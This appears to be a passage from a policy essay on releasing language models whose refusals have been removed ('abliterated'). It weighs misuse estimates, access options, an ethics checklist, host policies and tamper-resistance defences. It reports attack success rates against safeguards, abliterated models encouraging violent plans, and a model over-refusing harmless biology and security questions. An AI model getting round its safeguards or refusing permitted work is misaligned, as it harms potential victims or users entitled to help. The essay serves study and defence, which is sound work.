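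| 14 billion | Short snippets | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Removing refusals made no clear difference to the smallest model, which rarely refused and often failed. Some of its failed attempts copied the safe program and added a comment. The largest model went from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding. The middle model improved greatly on the longer programs but not on the short ones, where its original version had already succeeded 94% of the time.

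So an edit adds most when the original model can do the task but refuses. A researcher could use the same comparison to estimate what her own edited copy adds over the original. She would have to repeat it for each threat, because the middle model's refusal rate went from 5% to 73% when only the type of program changed. Carleo and colleagues tested only one family of models and one textbook flaw. An attacker would also still have to find a vulnerable system and break into it.

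For threats that involve physical work, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. With groups of about equal size, 5.2% of the group with models (4 people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (5 people).

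These numbers are too small to give a precise estimate. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with models to about 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot from mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

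Models have improved considerably since then, so the trial can't set an upper limit on what today's models add. It also compared people who had a model with people who didn't. A researcher who wants to publish a modified copy would learn more from comparing that copy with an ordinary model, but nobody seems to have tested this in a laboratory.

Samuel Hunter, of the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, worries more about encouragement than about information. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to violent plans, which could push an isolated person further. In one test that CBS News describes, an abliterated model greeted a question about setting up a fake charity for a terrorist organisation with "A clever and concerning plan!" Encouragement would raise *A* in the formula, the number of people who try, and tests of accuracy would not detect this. Hunter's concern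 is plausible, but there is little evidence yet on how often this happens.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A modified copy is usually about as capable as the open-weight model it came from, so the gap between open-weight and closed models limits what a release can add. According to NPR's summary, the *International AI Safety Report* puts the gap at less than a year. Tech Against Terrorism says some abliterated models are only months behind the leading ones.

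The gap can look larger on particular tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. On a simulated 32-step cyberattack, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5.

The unmodified Kimi K3 also attempted to develop exploits, so removing its refusals would add little misuse of that kind. The same is true of the open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues found refused almost nothing. Moonshot added more potential for misuse when it published the weights. Developers who want to know how much misuse their own release would add need to measure the safety gap beforehand, because a modified copy is likely to appear within days.

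The gap also gives defenders time, since companies can use the best closed models to find and repair vulnerabilities before open-weight models can exploit them. Researchers can also use the gap to make a rough forecast. If a developer finds that a helpful-only version of its newest closed model gives real help with a dangerous task, an open-weight model may be able to do the same within about a year. An estimate of *p*₁ based on last year's models will then be too low.

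### When "comparable models already exist" is a good argument

People who publish modified models often say that anyone who wants one can already get one, which would mean that *p*₁ is about equal to *p*₀. This can be true, but only if the existing model is as capable as the new one at the harmful task and the same people can find and run it. For example, if the existing model needs a server and a new one that is no more capable runs on a phone, the new one reaches people who could not realistically have used the old one.

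The argument is also weaker when it relies on a prediction. Someone who publishes the first modified copy of a new model might say that another person would have done it within three days anyway, so the release adds only the harm from those three days. But the three-day average comes from models that people did modify, so it doesn't show that someone will successfully modify every new model. Larger models also tend to be harder to modify, and some edits damage the model badly, as section 3 described. The first copy that works well may therefore remain the only one for some time.

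The argument can be correct for each release but wrong for all of them together. Suppose twenty people have each published a similar model. Withdrawing any one model would change almost nothing, because the other nineteen would still be available, but withdrawing all twenty would force some attackers to use something worse. Each publisher takes the others' releases as given, so most of the harm doesn't appear in anyone's estimate.

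Each publisher may still be right about their own release. They can't remove the other nineteen copies, and refusing to add a twentieth may accomplish very little. But a rule set by a host or a lawmaker would apply to all twenty, so the host or lawmaker has to estimate how much misuse all twenty add together.

### Two cases with invented numbers

Every number in these two cases is invented to show how the calculation works.

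**The twentieth version of a small model.** A researcher wants to publish a modified copy of a small model that already has nineteen modified versions. The threat is email fraud. If she publishes, 1,000 fraudsters a year will use the twenty versions, 50 to each version. A fraudster succeeds 2.1% of the time with his preferred version and 2.0% of the time with any other. Without any of the twenty, he would use an ordinary model and succeed 1.5% of the time. Each success costs a victim $5,000.

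Her copy adds 50 × (0.021 − 0.020) = 0.05 successful frauds a year, or one every twenty years, with average losses of $250 a year. Publishing looks reasonable if other psychologists would benefit even slightly from checking her results.

If each of the twenty publishers made this estimate, their figures would add up to one fraud a year. The fraudsters succeed 21 times a year with all twenty versions available and would succeed 15 times with none, so the versions together add six frauds a year, or $30,000 in losses. Five of those six frauds are missing from the publishers' estimates.

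Another researcher is the first to remove the refusals from a new open-weight model that is far more capable than earlier ones. The threat is break-ins at small businesses, which cost $50,000 each. Of the 1,000 people who attempt them each year, 200 could afford to run this model. Those 200 succeed 2% of the time with the best existing alternative and would succeed 6% of the time with her copy. The release would add 200 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 8 break-ins a year, or $400,000 in yearly losses.

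She should first check the 2% success rate without her copy, because attackers can now use the new model's unmodified version instead. If that version already helps with most break-ins, as Kimi K3 might, attackers could succeed 5.8% of the time without her copy, and her release would add only 0.4 break-ins a year. If the unmodified version refuses nearly everything, the estimate stays at 8 a year.

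Next she considers whether someone else would publish an equivalent copy. If someone were certain to do so within three days, her release would add 8 × 3/365, or about 0.07 break-ins, which is almost as low as the figure for the twentieth version of the small model. But suppose there is a one-in-four chance that nobody else publishes one within the year. Her expected addition is then 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 0.07, or about 2 break-ins, costing $100,000, and most of that comes from the case where nobody else publishes.

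She can test the prediction that someone else will publish a comparable copy by waiting a few weeks. If such copies appear, hers will add less misuse than it would have on the first day. If none appear, the argument for publishing was weaker than it looked, and she can still decide not to publish.

Rare, severe threats need a separate estimate. Suppose that 10 people a year try to cause a mass-casualty attack, that the model raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. On average, the release would then add one death a year. The trial by Hong and colleagues had a margin of error of several percentage points, so a trial like it couldn't come close to detecting a change that small. For threats like this, a researcher can't treat a study that found no significant difference as evidence that her release is safe. She also can't recall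 copies of the model that people have downloaded, so she couldn't undo the release if her estimate turned out to be wrong.

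## Choosing who gets the model and on what terms

A researcher has several options short of putting her model online for everyone. She can publish only her results, let a few named people test the model, run it on a server that others can query, or share the weights under certain conditions. The options differ in how much of her work other scientists can check, whom they keep out, and whether she can change or withdraw access later.

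### Six ways to release a model

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face argued that release is a gradient rather than a choice between open and closed. She described six levels, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems whose components are all public. At more open levels, more outsiders can examine a system, but its developer has less control over the risks.

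Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues for the middle of that range. It proposes that developers let people use a model, usually over the internet, without giving them the weights. The developer can then limit what people do with the model, and users can't modify it. Shevlane was writing about companies with powerful models of their own, but a researcher can do the same with an edited copy on a university server.

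The table adapts these ideas to a researcher who has a model without refusals or wants to use one.

| Option | What other researchers can check | Whom it stops | Whether she can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish results only | Her calculations, from the published scores | Everyone who can't make or find a similar model | Nothing to reverse; she can release more later |
| Share with named reviewers | Everything, but only the reviewers can do it | Everyone else, unless a reviewer leaks the model | Yes, if the reviewers work on her machine |
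| Get access through the developer | New prompts on the same model, if the developer admits them too | Anyone the developer turns down | Yes; the developer can end access |
| Host it, with checks on users | New prompts on the same model | People who fail the checks, and those she catches misusing it | Yes, except for answers people have saved |
| Gate the weights | Nearly everything, including the model's internal activity | The applicants she rejects, or nobody if approval is automatic | Only for people who haven't downloaded it |
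| Publish the weights under a licence | Nearly everything | People who obey licences | No |

How much access scientists need to replicate a study depends on what they want to check. Suppose a psychologist has used an edited model to study retaliation. A colleague can check her arithmetic using only the score she gave each answer, but he needs the answers themselves to check her scoring. To try new scenarios on the same model, he needs to query it, which he can do through a server. He needs the weights only to repeat her measurements on his own machine or to study the model's internal activity.

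A researcher who wants to know whether another researcher's finding holds for edited models in general would do better to edit a new copy of the original model than to reuse the first researcher's edited copy. Different edits of one model can have very different side effects, so a result from one edited copy may not hold for another. The new test requires the first researcher's scenes and settings and the exact version of the original model. The first researcher can publish all of these without releasing a model.

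Limiting access to named reviewers is a good choice when readers mainly need assurance that the model behaves as the paper reports. A journal could ask two or three people to run the tests on the researcher's machine, so that no copy leaves it. Readers would have to trust those reviewers, and nobody could repeat their work five years later if the researcher had deleted the model.

Hosting the model on a server is more work, because the researcher has to pay for the hardware, check who her users are, read enough of the traffic to notice misuse, and keep the same version online for as long as people cite the paper. She should also limit how many questions each user can ask, because someone who saves enough answers can train another model on them.

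A publisher can move from a closed option to a more open one at any time but can rarely move back. If she doesn't know how much misuse a release would add, she should therefore start with one of the most closed options. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* calls the release of open-weight models "potentially catastrophically irreversible", on the grounds that people can probably remove the guardrails from any of them. An edited copy of a small model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but its publisher couldn't recall it either.

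### Young's release decision

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, chose among these options for edited copies of ten open-weight models, and his ethics statement gives a reason for each choice. He published most of the copies openly, put five copies of one OLMo model behind a Hugging Face gate that approves every request automatically, and withheld five copies of one of Google's Gemma 2 models. He stored the models' answers to harmful prompts privately for scoring and did not release them.

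**Comparable models were already public.** Young found edited copies published by other people for nine of the ten original models. He tested some of the copies for five of those originals. For the other four, he confirmed only that copies existed and did not measure how often they still refused. He argues that comparable models are available, "not that they are equally effective".

Yet the added misuse depends on how effective the existing copies are. If the existing copy of a model refuses half of harmful requests and Young's refuses one in twenty, an attacker gains by switching to Young's. Young could have checked this by running the same test on the other four.

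He also compared each copy only with other edits of the same original, which could mislead him in either direction. If an edited model from another family writes convincing emails equally well, the OLMo copies add very little to what a fraudster can already do, even though nobody had published an edited copy of that OLMo version before.

**The gate records access.** Young gated the OLMo copies because he found no public equivalent. By his own test, that made them the most likely to add misuse and the most in need of a barrier. The gate requires a Hugging Face account and passes the requester's contact details to Young, but he acknowledges that it doesn't limit who can get the weights.

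With the record, Young can write to everyone who downloaded a copy if he finds a fault in the model, and an investigator might get a name, if the person gave a real one. Having to log in may also put off a few casual users. But anyone who downloads a copy could upload it somewhere without a gate, and the record wouldn't include the people who got it there.

Manual approval would have kept some people out, but the work may be too much for a single researcher. If 300 people applied and each application took 20 minutes to check, he would spend 100 hours checking them, and he would have to continue for as long as the model stayed online. He would also have to decide what to do about a student with no publications, or an applicant from a university he had never heard of. If he couldn't take this on, he could have shared the OLMo copies only with reviewers. An automatic gate is reasonable for a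 model that he would have been willing to publish openly.

**The licence might forbid redistribution.** Google's policy for Gemma bans "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". Young couldn't tell whether he was allowed to redistribute his edited copies, so he kept them private. This is a sound legal reason, but it has little to do with safety, because other people had already published edited copies of the same Gemma model. He withheld the copies that had public equivalents and gave those that had none to anyone who logged in. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but the same estimate of harm couldn't justify both.

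The published copies also come with licences. Most of the originals had a permissive licence, and Young added the restrictions of a responsible-use licence to their copies. One original's licence allows only non-commercial research, and its copies keep that licence. As Young writes, a licence "is not a technical control". A company's lawyers will read it, and it may give Young grounds to complain to a host about misuse, but someone already prepared to commit fraud will ignore it. That person could also download the original model, which doesn't carry the added restrictions, and edit it themselves.

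Young gives two purposes for releasing the weights. One is to let others rerun his tests on the exact models he measured, because rebuilding them from saved settings on different hardware gave slightly different results. The other is to provide fixed examples for people building defences against edited models or tools to detect them. Both are good reasons to give the weights to researchers, but manual approval or a private arrangement would have been enough for either purpose. His only argument for giving them to everyone else is that comparable models exist.

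Keeping the harmful answers private is sensible because someone who doesn't know how to run a model could still use a published collection of them, and a search engine could index it. But it achieves less than it seems to, since anyone can put the same prompts to the published copies and get similar answers. The precaution protects most for the Gemma copies, which nobody else can query.

### Researchers who keep the weights

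Other researchers publish their methods but withhold the modified models. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) tests a defence that trains a model to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous requests if someone removes its refusals. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft Azure, had to remove the refusals from his own models for the test, which left him with the same kinds of weights and answers that Young had to make decisions about.

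Russinovich releases the code, the settings and a numeric verdict on each answer. He withholds all the models, including the defended versions that still refuse, and keeps the text of the answers under access controls. Vetted researchers can ask for the full scoring rules and the worked examples. Readers can recompute his averages from the numeric verdicts but can't check whether a particular verdict was right. He acknowledges that nobody can reproduce the exact training runs from the public code alone.

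This loss matters because automatic judges can disagree widely about the same answers, as they did in Young's earlier work. Letting a few outside experts read a sample of the text would make up for much of the loss.

Russinovich's reasons for withholding the answers apply to many other studies. A wrong answer to a hazardous request can still contain real steps from a dangerous procedure, and its errors can make the procedure more dangerous to whoever tries it. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from the defended models might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. A researcher therefore can't assume that an answer is safe to publish just because an expert has judged it incorrect.

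He also argues for withholding on the grounds that methods for removing refusals are already public, which is close to Young's reason for publishing. If anyone can make a modified model, releasing one more copy adds little misuse, but it also adds little for other scientists, who can make their own. The availability of these methods favours publishing only when scientists need that exact copy and can't get it through a more restricted route.

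The psychologist would usually do well to follow Russinovich's example. She can publish her scenes, scores and code, let qualified people read a sample of the answers, and withhold the weights unless someone gives a good reason for needing them. Young has a stronger case for sharing weights because he studies the edited models themselves, while she studies how people retaliate.

### Who gets vetted access now

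A researcher who uses a less restricted model through its developer doesn't have the weights, so she can't publish or lose them. The developer checks who she is, can see how she uses the model, and can shut off her access. Most programmes that offer this kind of access are for cybersecurity.

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. Individuals could join by verifying their identity, and companies could apply for a whole team. Security researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. Independent researchers could therefore join if they did defensive security work.

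Anthropic started with a narrower group, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. It describes the model as the first able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. The count comes from Anthropic, where the team works, but it suggests that a model can do a lot of protective work without being released to the public.

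Anthropic has since applied the same idea to its products by reserving Mythos 5.1, the less filtered version of Fable 5.1, for vetted users.

Government institutes can get more access. In its July evaluation, AISI tested both companies' models with the classifiers switched off. Such institutes have a legal mandate, secure premises and government-vetted staff, none of which a university department can easily match.

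A psychologist who studies retaliation falls outside the security programmes, and joining one wouldn't solve her problem. These programmes relax filters for cybersecurity, and in Anthropic's case for biology too, but the refusals she gets probably come from the model's training. She needs a helpful-only model, and no public programme seems to offer one to social scientists.

A developer could fill this gap without giving her the model. She could send her scenes to the developer's staff, who would run them on both a helpful-only version and the ordinary version and return the answers for comparison. The developer would see every prompt before running it, and the model would never leave the developer's servers. In return, the developer would have to promise to keep the helpful-only version available for replication and not to block results it dislikes. She should get both promises in writing,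 because a company that chooses its own researchers may be tempted to favour the friendly ones.

Until such an arrangement exists, researchers excluded from the programmes can edit an open-weight model themselves or pay a company that has already edited one.

### A company that sells access

Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, rents out open-weight models that it has edited to remove refusals. At the end of August 2026, it launched an edited copy of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Customers use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company seems to be targeting developers who are tired of refusals, particularly from Anthropic, whose Fable 5 had annoyed many customers by declining harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity.

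Abliteration.ai argues that defenders need to reproduce an attacker's behaviour to prepare for it. A co-founder named Devon said the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. The company's website, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, also offers the model for writing training data and for machine-learning research.

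Part of this argument is sound, since commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's defenders in July. But some open-weight models refuse almost nothing even before anyone edits them.

GLM-5.3 may not have needed much editing. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, attackers using simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, but if these figures are roughly right, the edit removed safeguards that were already weak. The service may matter more than the edit because it saves customers from running a large model themselves. That helps a criminal without the right hardware as much as it helps a small security firm.

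The company claims that the edit left the model's reasoning and coding "unchanged". Other edits have had side effects, so a customer should test the edited model against the original before accepting this claim.

Abliteration.ai has few safeguards. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. SC Media reports that the company was working on ways to prevent violence but hadn't yet introduced robust identity verification. A company that hosts a model can find out who its customers are, which someone who publishes weights can't do, but Abliteration.ai was doing little to find out.

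The Policy Gateway lets customers write rules that the software applies to each request by allowing, refusing or rewriting it, removing private details, or passing it to a person. This can stop a hospital's staff from exposing patient records, or a firm's users from getting help with harassment. It doesn't stop a customer who wants to do harm, because that customer writes the rules.

The service also retains no data by default. Many honest customers have good reasons to want this, including a psychologist whose scenes describe real cases, but the company may then have nothing to examine if the police ask about an attack. The gateway can send a log of its decisions to the customer's own systems, but a customer under suspicion would then hold the evidence.

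Critics object to the business as a whole. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to do harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expects a grey market in copies of mainstream models with their safeguards removed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is alarmed that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. None of them cites a case of someone using this service to cause harm, though there would be few such cases to find, because the service is new and keeps no records.

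Security firms disagree about how useful models without refusals are. Some told TechCrunch that such models help with advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. In a small experiment by David and Gervais, training on examples of authorised work raised models' scores far more than suppressing refusals did, which supports fine-tuning.

The objections to identity checks, mainly cost and privacy, are weaker here than for a lone researcher with a gated model. A company that already takes payments can verify its customers, and it can keep logs for a limited period and read them only if someone reports abuse. With both measures, the service would resemble the access that Shevlane proposed. The Combating Terrorism Center argues that obligations should extend to companies that run models for other people, which would include this one.

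The service appeals to the psychologist because it would probably accept her, but it is a poor scientific instrument. She would depend on the company for the technical details she needs to check for side effects, and the company could replace the model halfway through her study. She should at least get a written commitment to a fixed version, because without one other scientists couldn't repeat her work.

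### A checklist for an ethics board

Young states that his study needed no review, and many similar projects will never reach a review board. Universities can still ask for a review of any project that makes a model without refusals or collects its answers. Some projects will need one anyway because people have to read the model's answers. Russinovich rated the answers himself and put off hiring outside raters until he had consulted a review board.

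A board can ask the researcher for written answers to these questions before she obtains or makes the model, and again before she releases anything.

1. **Why won't an ordinary model do?** She should provide refusal counts for each condition from a pilot, and show that the missing answers could change her conclusion. A security tester should show which tasks the ordinary model declined, and whether a filter or the model itself was responsible.

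2. **Has she asked a developer for access?** A refusal or an unanswered request doesn't prove that she needs her own copy, but the board should know whether she tried.

3. **What will other scientists need in order to check her main result?** She should list the scores, answers, prompts, settings and weights separately and say who needs each. If nobody needs the weights, she shouldn't release them.

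4. **What could someone do with the release that they can't do now?** She should name a specific threat and compare her model with the best alternative an attacker could get, including unmodified models and edited models from other families. "Similar models exist" isn't enough unless she has tested one. If she can't estimate the risk, she should start with results only.

5. **Does the original model's licence allow her to share the copy?** Someone who understands licences should read it. Permission from the licence doesn't settle whether the release is safe, so this answer can't stand in for the previous one.

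6. **Who will approve requests, and by what rule?** If approval is automatic, the board should judge the release as if it were open. If a person decides, the rule should let in a qualified researcher who has no university post, perhaps with a reference from someone who knows her work. The board should also know who will take over when the researcher changes jobs.

7. **Who will read the model's answers?** Raters may spend weeks on descriptions of cruelty or abuse. They should see examples before they agree, be free to stop without losing pay for work they have done, and have someone to talk to.

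8. **Where will she keep the answers, and for how long?** They should sit in encrypted storage that only named people can open, apart from the data she plans to publish. The same goes for answers an expert has judged to be wrong. She should set a date for deleting them, late enough that someone can still investigate a dispute about the results. If she uses a commercial service, she should find out what it retains.

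9. **Where will she keep the weights?** She should list every copy, including backups and those on collaborators' machines, and record a digital fingerprint of each file so that she can recognise it if it turns up elsewhere. An agent that can take actions also needs the isolation described in the section on adversarial tests.

10. **How will she withdraw the model if something goes wrong?** The plan should say what would trigger a withdrawal, such as a credible report of misuse or the discovery that the model is more capable than she thought. It should name a person who can act within a day and a deputy for when that person is away. On a server, they can switch the model off. With gated weights, they can close the gate and ask everyone on the record to delete their copies, though they can't make them do it. With open weights, they can remove the original listing and ask hosts to take down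 other copies, and the board should assume that some will remain. The researcher should rehearse the plan once before release, even if that only means checking that the deputy has the password.

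## What model hosts, developers and lawmakers can do

A researcher who wants to withdraw a model she published openly has to ask hosts to remove copies that others have uploaded. For modified language models, the host is usually Hugging Face, which also sets the rules for what others can publish there.

### Hugging Face's policy and its practice

Hugging Face restricts models mainly by their purpose. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, quotes its bans on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. It can also act case by case on models that fit none of its listed categories, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause allowing this gives no criteria or process.

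Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this as a duty on Australian users, so it probably doesn't bind most people who upload modified models.

None of these clauses mentions refusals. A model that answers everything will write malware if someone asks, but its maker may have had another purpose. The developer of one program for removing refusals says the edit just turns a model into "an answering machine". He also claims that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by the news site Transformer. The public software projects that 10a Labs found don't support his claim about demand, since the largest group was general-purpose chatbots.

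The Transformer report, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), examined how Hugging Face applies its policy. In early October 2026, the company took down a copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader still had another abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 on the site in November. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Someone else's copy came with a claim that its makers had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others.

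A vague policy can't explain all of these cases. An uploader who advertises ransomware is offering something the ban on malicious code covers. Other cases are harder to judge because "offensive security" is also the usual term for attacking systems with the owner's permission.

Hugging Face would do better to judge models by what their makers added than by their names. If it acts mainly on names, an uploader can keep the same weights online under a blander name, and researchers lose a frank description of what they are downloading. A model that someone has trained on malware deserves stricter treatment than one that has only had its refusals removed.

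GitHub, which hosts software, has a similar problem with code that demonstrates security flaws. When it restricts such a project, it contacts the owners where possible, keeps the restriction temporary where feasible, and offers an appeal. It also recommends that owners describe any harmful content in a disclaimer. Hugging Face could easily adopt the notice and the disclaimer, and it already has a complaints address. Temporary restrictions suit models less well, because an exploit loses much of its value once people have repaired the flaw, whereas a model without refusals can still help fraudsters after the restriction ends.

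### Removing models, hiding them, or asking for identification

Tech Against Terrorism wants hosts to go further. CBS News summarises its proposal as a ban on stripped models in public repositories, but The National quotes milder wording. In that version, the group asks companies to keep modified copies that fail an independent test out of search, recommendations and app stores, and to verify the identity of anyone who wants access. A psychologist willing to identify herself could still get a model under those rules.

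Tech Against Terrorism's own benchmark scores how consistently a model refuses. If the independent test resembled it, a model that answers everything would always fail, even if its answers were useless to a terrorist. But most of the models that failed in October were not abliterated, and most of these would stay in search results because the proposal covers only modified copies. An attacker could use them instead.

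Yacine Jernite, who heads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many. He called some of the recommendations "incompatible with open research" and argued that "abliterated" doesn't mean "harmful". He gave the example of Hugging Face using Chinese open-weight models to investigate the July break-in. This is a good argument for keeping open-weight models available, but it doesn't show that defenders need abliterated ones, since some unmodified open-weight models refuse almost no security work.

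Jernite has a stronger case on research into the models themselves. Lin and colleagues counted uncensored models by looking through Hugging Face's listings, as did 10a Labs. Such counts would be harder if the company hid the models, though it could give researchers a separate index. Identity checks would also deter researchers who can't safely give their names, such as someone studying extremism under a government that treats the subject as a crime. Hugging Face could accept a professional reference from them instead of identity papers.

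People who oppose delisting often call it symbolic because copies persist elsewhere, and there is some evidence for this. Lin and colleagues found many of the models they studied on other platforms too. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described a similar case in July 2025. After the website CivitAI banned models that make sexual deepfakes, people uploaded many of them to Hugging Face as an archive, and a public tool let anyone search it. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models after Transformer sent it their addresses.

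The CivitAI case shows that a ban on one site fails when a bigger site takes the copies and somebody indexes them, though we can't tell from this case how many people gave up before they found the archive. Because Hugging Face is the largest public repository, any models it removed would have to move somewhere with fewer visitors.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering ready-made models to everyone is a different matter. In the formula for added misuse, hiding a model lowers *A*, the number of people who try, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

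The benefit of hiding a model depends heavily on which users cause the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 casual users each cause $100 of harm a year and 100 determined users each cause $10,000. If hiding the model stops 60% of the casual users and 5% of the determined ones, the number of users falls from 1,000 to 455, but the harm falls only from $1,090,000 to $986,000, a little under 10%. Hiding a model would prevent a larger share of the harm from sexual images of classmates or harassing messages, because casual users probably cause much of it.

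Hugging Face could test whether hiding models from search reduces downloads. It could take pairs of similar models, randomly hide one of each pair, and compare downloads over the following months. It would also have to watch for copies appearing on other sites. If downloads of the hidden models barely fell, the critics would be right that hiding models does little.

Hosts can also restrict a model without removing it. In 2022, Hugging Face did this with GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan. It first turned off the box that let visitors try the model on its page and the button that launched it on a server. People with some technical skill could still download the model until the company later blocked access completely. For a model that has only lost its refusals, turning off those two features would put off many casual users and have almost no effect on scientists,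 who need to run an unchanging copy themselves anyway.

Even strict rules on modified copies leave the originals available. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. That model's safeguards were already weak, so a host that removed every modified copy would take away only part of what an attacker could use.

### Making refusals harder to remove

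Before giving a model to a host, developers can train it to resist tampering. One method is to simulate someone removing the refusals during training and reward the model if it still refuses afterwards. Another is to train the model so that its refusals depend on more of its parts. Both methods aim to make refusals much harder to remove without damaging the model.

This training takes time and has to be repeated for every new model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) proposes a faster defence that makes small changes to a finished model. The changes produce a strong false signal when the model receives a harmful request, so software that tries to find and remove the source of the refusals removes the false signal instead. One run takes about two minutes on a single processor.

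The defence worked well against standard removal software. Across six families of models, fewer than 10% of harmful requests succeeded after the software had been used. For one Llama 3 model, the rate was 85% without the defence and 1.8% with it. A more thorough automated program got 88.7% of requests answered on the undefended model and 18% on the defended one.

The rate rose to 65% against an attacker who knew about the defence and kept adapting. The best of the trained defences did only slightly better, at 58%. Muhamed and colleagues also assumed that the attacker wouldn't retrain the model and didn't have the original without the defence. Because of the second assumption, the defence can't protect any model whose original weights are already public.

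Other defences have done no better under serious attack. Russinovich reports that researchers broke two earlier tamper-resistant methods in 2026. The developers of a third measured escape rates of 49% to 68% in their own tests. Another 2026 study found that attackers who retrain a model while preserving its abilities can defeat this kind of defence in general. Russinovich concludes that testers have to design a new attack for each defended model, because an attack tuned to the undefended version will make almost any defence look strong.

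A defence that stops only automated tools still has some value. Amateurs probably make many of the modified copies that appear within days of a release, and they might fail on a defended model. But one specialist who succeeds can upload a working copy for everyone else. The value of the defence therefore depends partly on how hosts handle that first copy.

According to The National, Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test how hard it is to remove each model's guardrails, publish the results, and hold back any new model that fails a common test. If that common test applied to models after someone had removed their guardrails, hardly any open-weight model would pass, because guardrails can probably be removed from all of them, according to a Combating Terrorism Center article by the group's founder. The group also says it isn't asking for an end to open-weight release, so it would have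 to set a lower bar, such as resisting the free removal tools for a certain number of hours.

Publishing the results of a stripping test is the more useful half of the proposal, because it would give researchers and hosts an estimate of the safety gap on the day of release. The estimate would go out of date as attacks improved, so the developer would have to repeat the test and say which attacks it had used.

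Resistance hinders research even when it works perfectly. An outside tester couldn't measure what the model does without its refusals, and the psychologist couldn't make an edited copy to fill the gaps in her data. A developer that hardens a model could make up for this by letting both submit prompts to its helpful-only version. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain why abliteration works, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about such models. According to 何, Arditi wants research into a middle way that would let people customise a model without removing nearly all of its safeguards. For the psychologist, that might mean a model that will play a cruel character but won't explain how to make a weapon.

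Developers could also leave hazardous knowledge out of the training data, as Tech Against Terrorism recommends. This would have almost no effect on the psychologist's work, because her characters don't need to know any virology. But it can't help with models that developers have already trained, and OpenAI's partial attempt with gpt-oss made little difference to the model's ability in biology.

### A defence that gives false answers

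In Fool's Gold, the defence from the previous section that makes a tampered model give wrong answers, Russinovich assumes that the attacker will remove the refusals.

He begins with hazardous requests that the original model refuses. He has a tampered copy answer them, then rewrite each answer with one critical element wrong, such as a quantity or the order of the steps. The rest stays fluent and confident. He trains the model to produce these false answers while software simulates the removal of its refusals. He also trains the intact model to keep refusing hazardous requests and to answer ordinary ones as before. In a second stage, the model generates new answers in the simulated state, an automatic judge grades them, and the training favours the flawed ones.

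A harmless version of the experiment shows that a model can learn to behave differently after tampering. Russinovich trained a model to output a fixed marker, either while simulating the removal of refusals or in the ordinary way. After the simulated training, the intact model produced the marker in 0.55% of its responses and the tampered model in 99.98%. After ordinary training, the rates were 78.31% for the intact model and 0.14% for the tampered one.

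He then tested the full defence on eight models, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. In those seven, the judge found a fatal flaw, one that would make the procedure fail as written, in 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests the models hadn't trained on. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in tampered models without the defence. An expert who checked a sample without knowing the judge's verdicts confirmed 85.7% of the fatal ones but also found flaws in many answers that the judge had passed. Correcting for the judge's errors roughly halves the estimated effect of the defence.

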